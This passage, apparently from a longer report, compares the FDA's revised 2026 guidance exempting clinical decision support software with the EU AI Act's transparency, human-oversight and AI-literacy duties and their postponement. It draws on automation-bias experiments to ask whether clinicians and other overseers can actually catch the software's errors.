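A developer can sometimes make software exempt by giving users more information, without correcting any of its recommendations. In another of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments does not qualify because it does not supply the full studies behind the ranking, identify those that best match the patient, or include considerations such as the warnings on drug labels. A similar tool for chemotherapy drugs provides all of this and qualifies.

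These documents help only if clinicians open them and recognise errors. Suppose software is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, clinicians review half of its recommendations, and they recognise 60% of the errors they review. They will catch 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 errors and miss 7. Even if they reviewed every recommendation, they would miss 4. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians accepted some wrong answers even with the cited texts in front of them.

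The requirement to show how the software reached its recommendation is especially hard for a language model to meet, because its explanation may not match how it actually produced the recommendation. A clinician can check a cited guideline more reliably, if the cited passage settles the question.

### Decisions that leave no time for review

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it displays all its evidence. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event can go unregulated, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

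The FDA's reason is that automation bias increases when users have no time to consider other information. The chemical-plant experiments support this, since participants checked fewer alarms when they had more work to do. Regulating an urgent tool as a device allows the FDA to demand evidence that the tool is safe and effective when clinicians can't check it, although it doesn't give them more time.

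But users can also lack time when the decision isn't urgent. The FDA's kidney example assumes that the clinician will have enough time and training to understand the guidelines. That assumption may be wrong if a doctor uses the list during a short appointment, even if the treatment could wait a week.

The guidance gives examples of time-critical decisions but does not define the term. One example is predicting hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements, so the term can cover more than emergencies. An article in the National Law Review warns that it could apply to many healthcare settings. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers the revised policy much more permissive and thinks even fairly specific recommendations for acutely ill patients may now be exempt.

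### What the FDA changed in 2026

In its previous guidance, from September 2022, the FDA treated urgency and a high level of automation as signs that software would replace a clinician's judgement. It assessed both under the third criterion, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* describes. The revision of 6 January 2026 moved them to the fourth criterion but left one reference to urgency under the third, which the FDA removed on 29 January. In a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion, so urgent software remains a device.

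A more important change affects software that gives only one recommendation. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates For Digital Health And Wellness*, exempt software previously had to offer a list. The FDA still considers that a single directive fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also dropped wording that had excluded software producing a risk score.

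The FDA's examples include software that recommends one antibiotic and software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Adding inappropriate antibiotics to the recommendation is unlikely to make anyone safer. But software that makes a wrong diagnosis may also wrongly rule out the correct one, so the clinician would see only the wrong answer.

The experiments give some reason to worry about this, though they don't show that the old rule offered much protection. In the military simulation by Rovira and colleagues, wrong output from the more reliable aids did more harm when those aids did more than list the options. But the FDA already allowed ranked lists, so clinicians could simply accept the first item.

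### The dispute over the exemption

FDA commissioner Makary said the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

Critics thought the 2022 version was too strict. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes complaints that the 2022 guidance added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. According to the trade publication RAPS, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb objected that the policy could hold back tools that work alongside a patient's health record and combine several complex streams of data. Such tools may be among the most useful, but they are hard to review because the clinician would have to weigh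 the same data to know whether the software had weighed them correctly.

Other critics doubt that clinicians will review the software's reasoning. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) argues that doctors short of time may not click through the explanations, especially when the output looks reasonable and their workplace rewards speed. Ranji also worries that wider use could increase automation bias and leave new clinicians too dependent on software for routine tasks.

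Poor review does not by itself make the exemption harmful, because doctors also make mistakes without software. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study still did better with the system than without it. The exemption is riskier if the software is less accurate than its users, and none of the exemption's criteria rules that out.

Some healthcare providers don't want to be responsible for finding errors. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments but proposes no change in policy. Provider groups responded that developers should be accountable for these devices' safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is about regulated devices,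 but it applies even more strongly to exempt software, where a clinician's review replaces the FDA's.

### What the AI Act requires providers to disclose

The AI Act requires the same remedies rather than exempting systems that provide them. Articles 13 and 14 apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't rely on human checking alone, since these systems must also meet requirements for accuracy and risk management.

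Article 13 requires providers to give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The instructions must include the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and accuracy metrics, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and help deployers interpret the output. According to the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, these duties address the opacity and complexity of some AI systems.

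Article 13 does not require predictive values, the metric that users most need. Students in the drone experiment by Du and colleagues did best with them. Because predictive values depend on how common the event is, a deployer working where true cases are rarer than in the provider's test set would need to recalculate them before giving them to staff.

The duty to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy may be more useful. If users can recognise those circumstances at work, the disclosure could help them decide when to check, as knowing about fog did in the earlier example. But the instructions go to the deployer, which must still pass the relevant parts on to the person using the system.

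### What the AI Act expects of human overseers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
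- intervene or stop the system

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard if it comes only from a warning. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, practice with staged misses prepared trainees for the aid's first miss far better than a warning alone. Article 14 does not require such practice, though a provider or deployer could use it to comply. Letting people override a system also has a drawback, because they often reject correct advice from systems that are more accurate than they are.

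Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example from their faces) because a wrong match can do serious harm. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

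If two people each catch 60% of wrong matches and their errors are unrelated, 16% (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. Up to 40% get through if the same faces confuse both people. Skitka found no significant benefit from a second crew member in simulated flights, but those pairs worked together. Separate checks should help more, especially if neither person knows what the other decided.

Unlike the FDA's exemption, Article 14 has no special category for urgent decisions. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider of an emergency triage system must still make oversight possible, even if the person in charge has only seconds to disagree.

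### Later deadlines and a weaker duty to train

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

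According to the regulation's recitals, the postponement was due to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Developers had less guidance than lawmakers expected, which made compliance more burdensome. Because of the postponement, there is no record yet of how well mandatory oversight works under these articles.

The amendments also narrow one of the grounds for classifying AI as high-risk. An AI component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and not if it is solely for assisting users or for convenience. As with the US exemption, the classification depends largely on the purpose the developer declares. But people can come to depend on a convenience feature for their safety, as the drivers in Death Valley did with their navigation devices.

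Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the amendment, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported that the negotiators' text did not require providers and deployers to guarantee a specific level for each individual.

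Lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the requirements as softened. It is unclear how much protection this removes, because the original duty, like the revised one, did not specify what staff had to be able to do. In the Pakistani trial, even a 20-hour course, probably longer than many employers would provide, did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice. Neither version of Article 4 requires staff to practise on wrong answers from the system they use.
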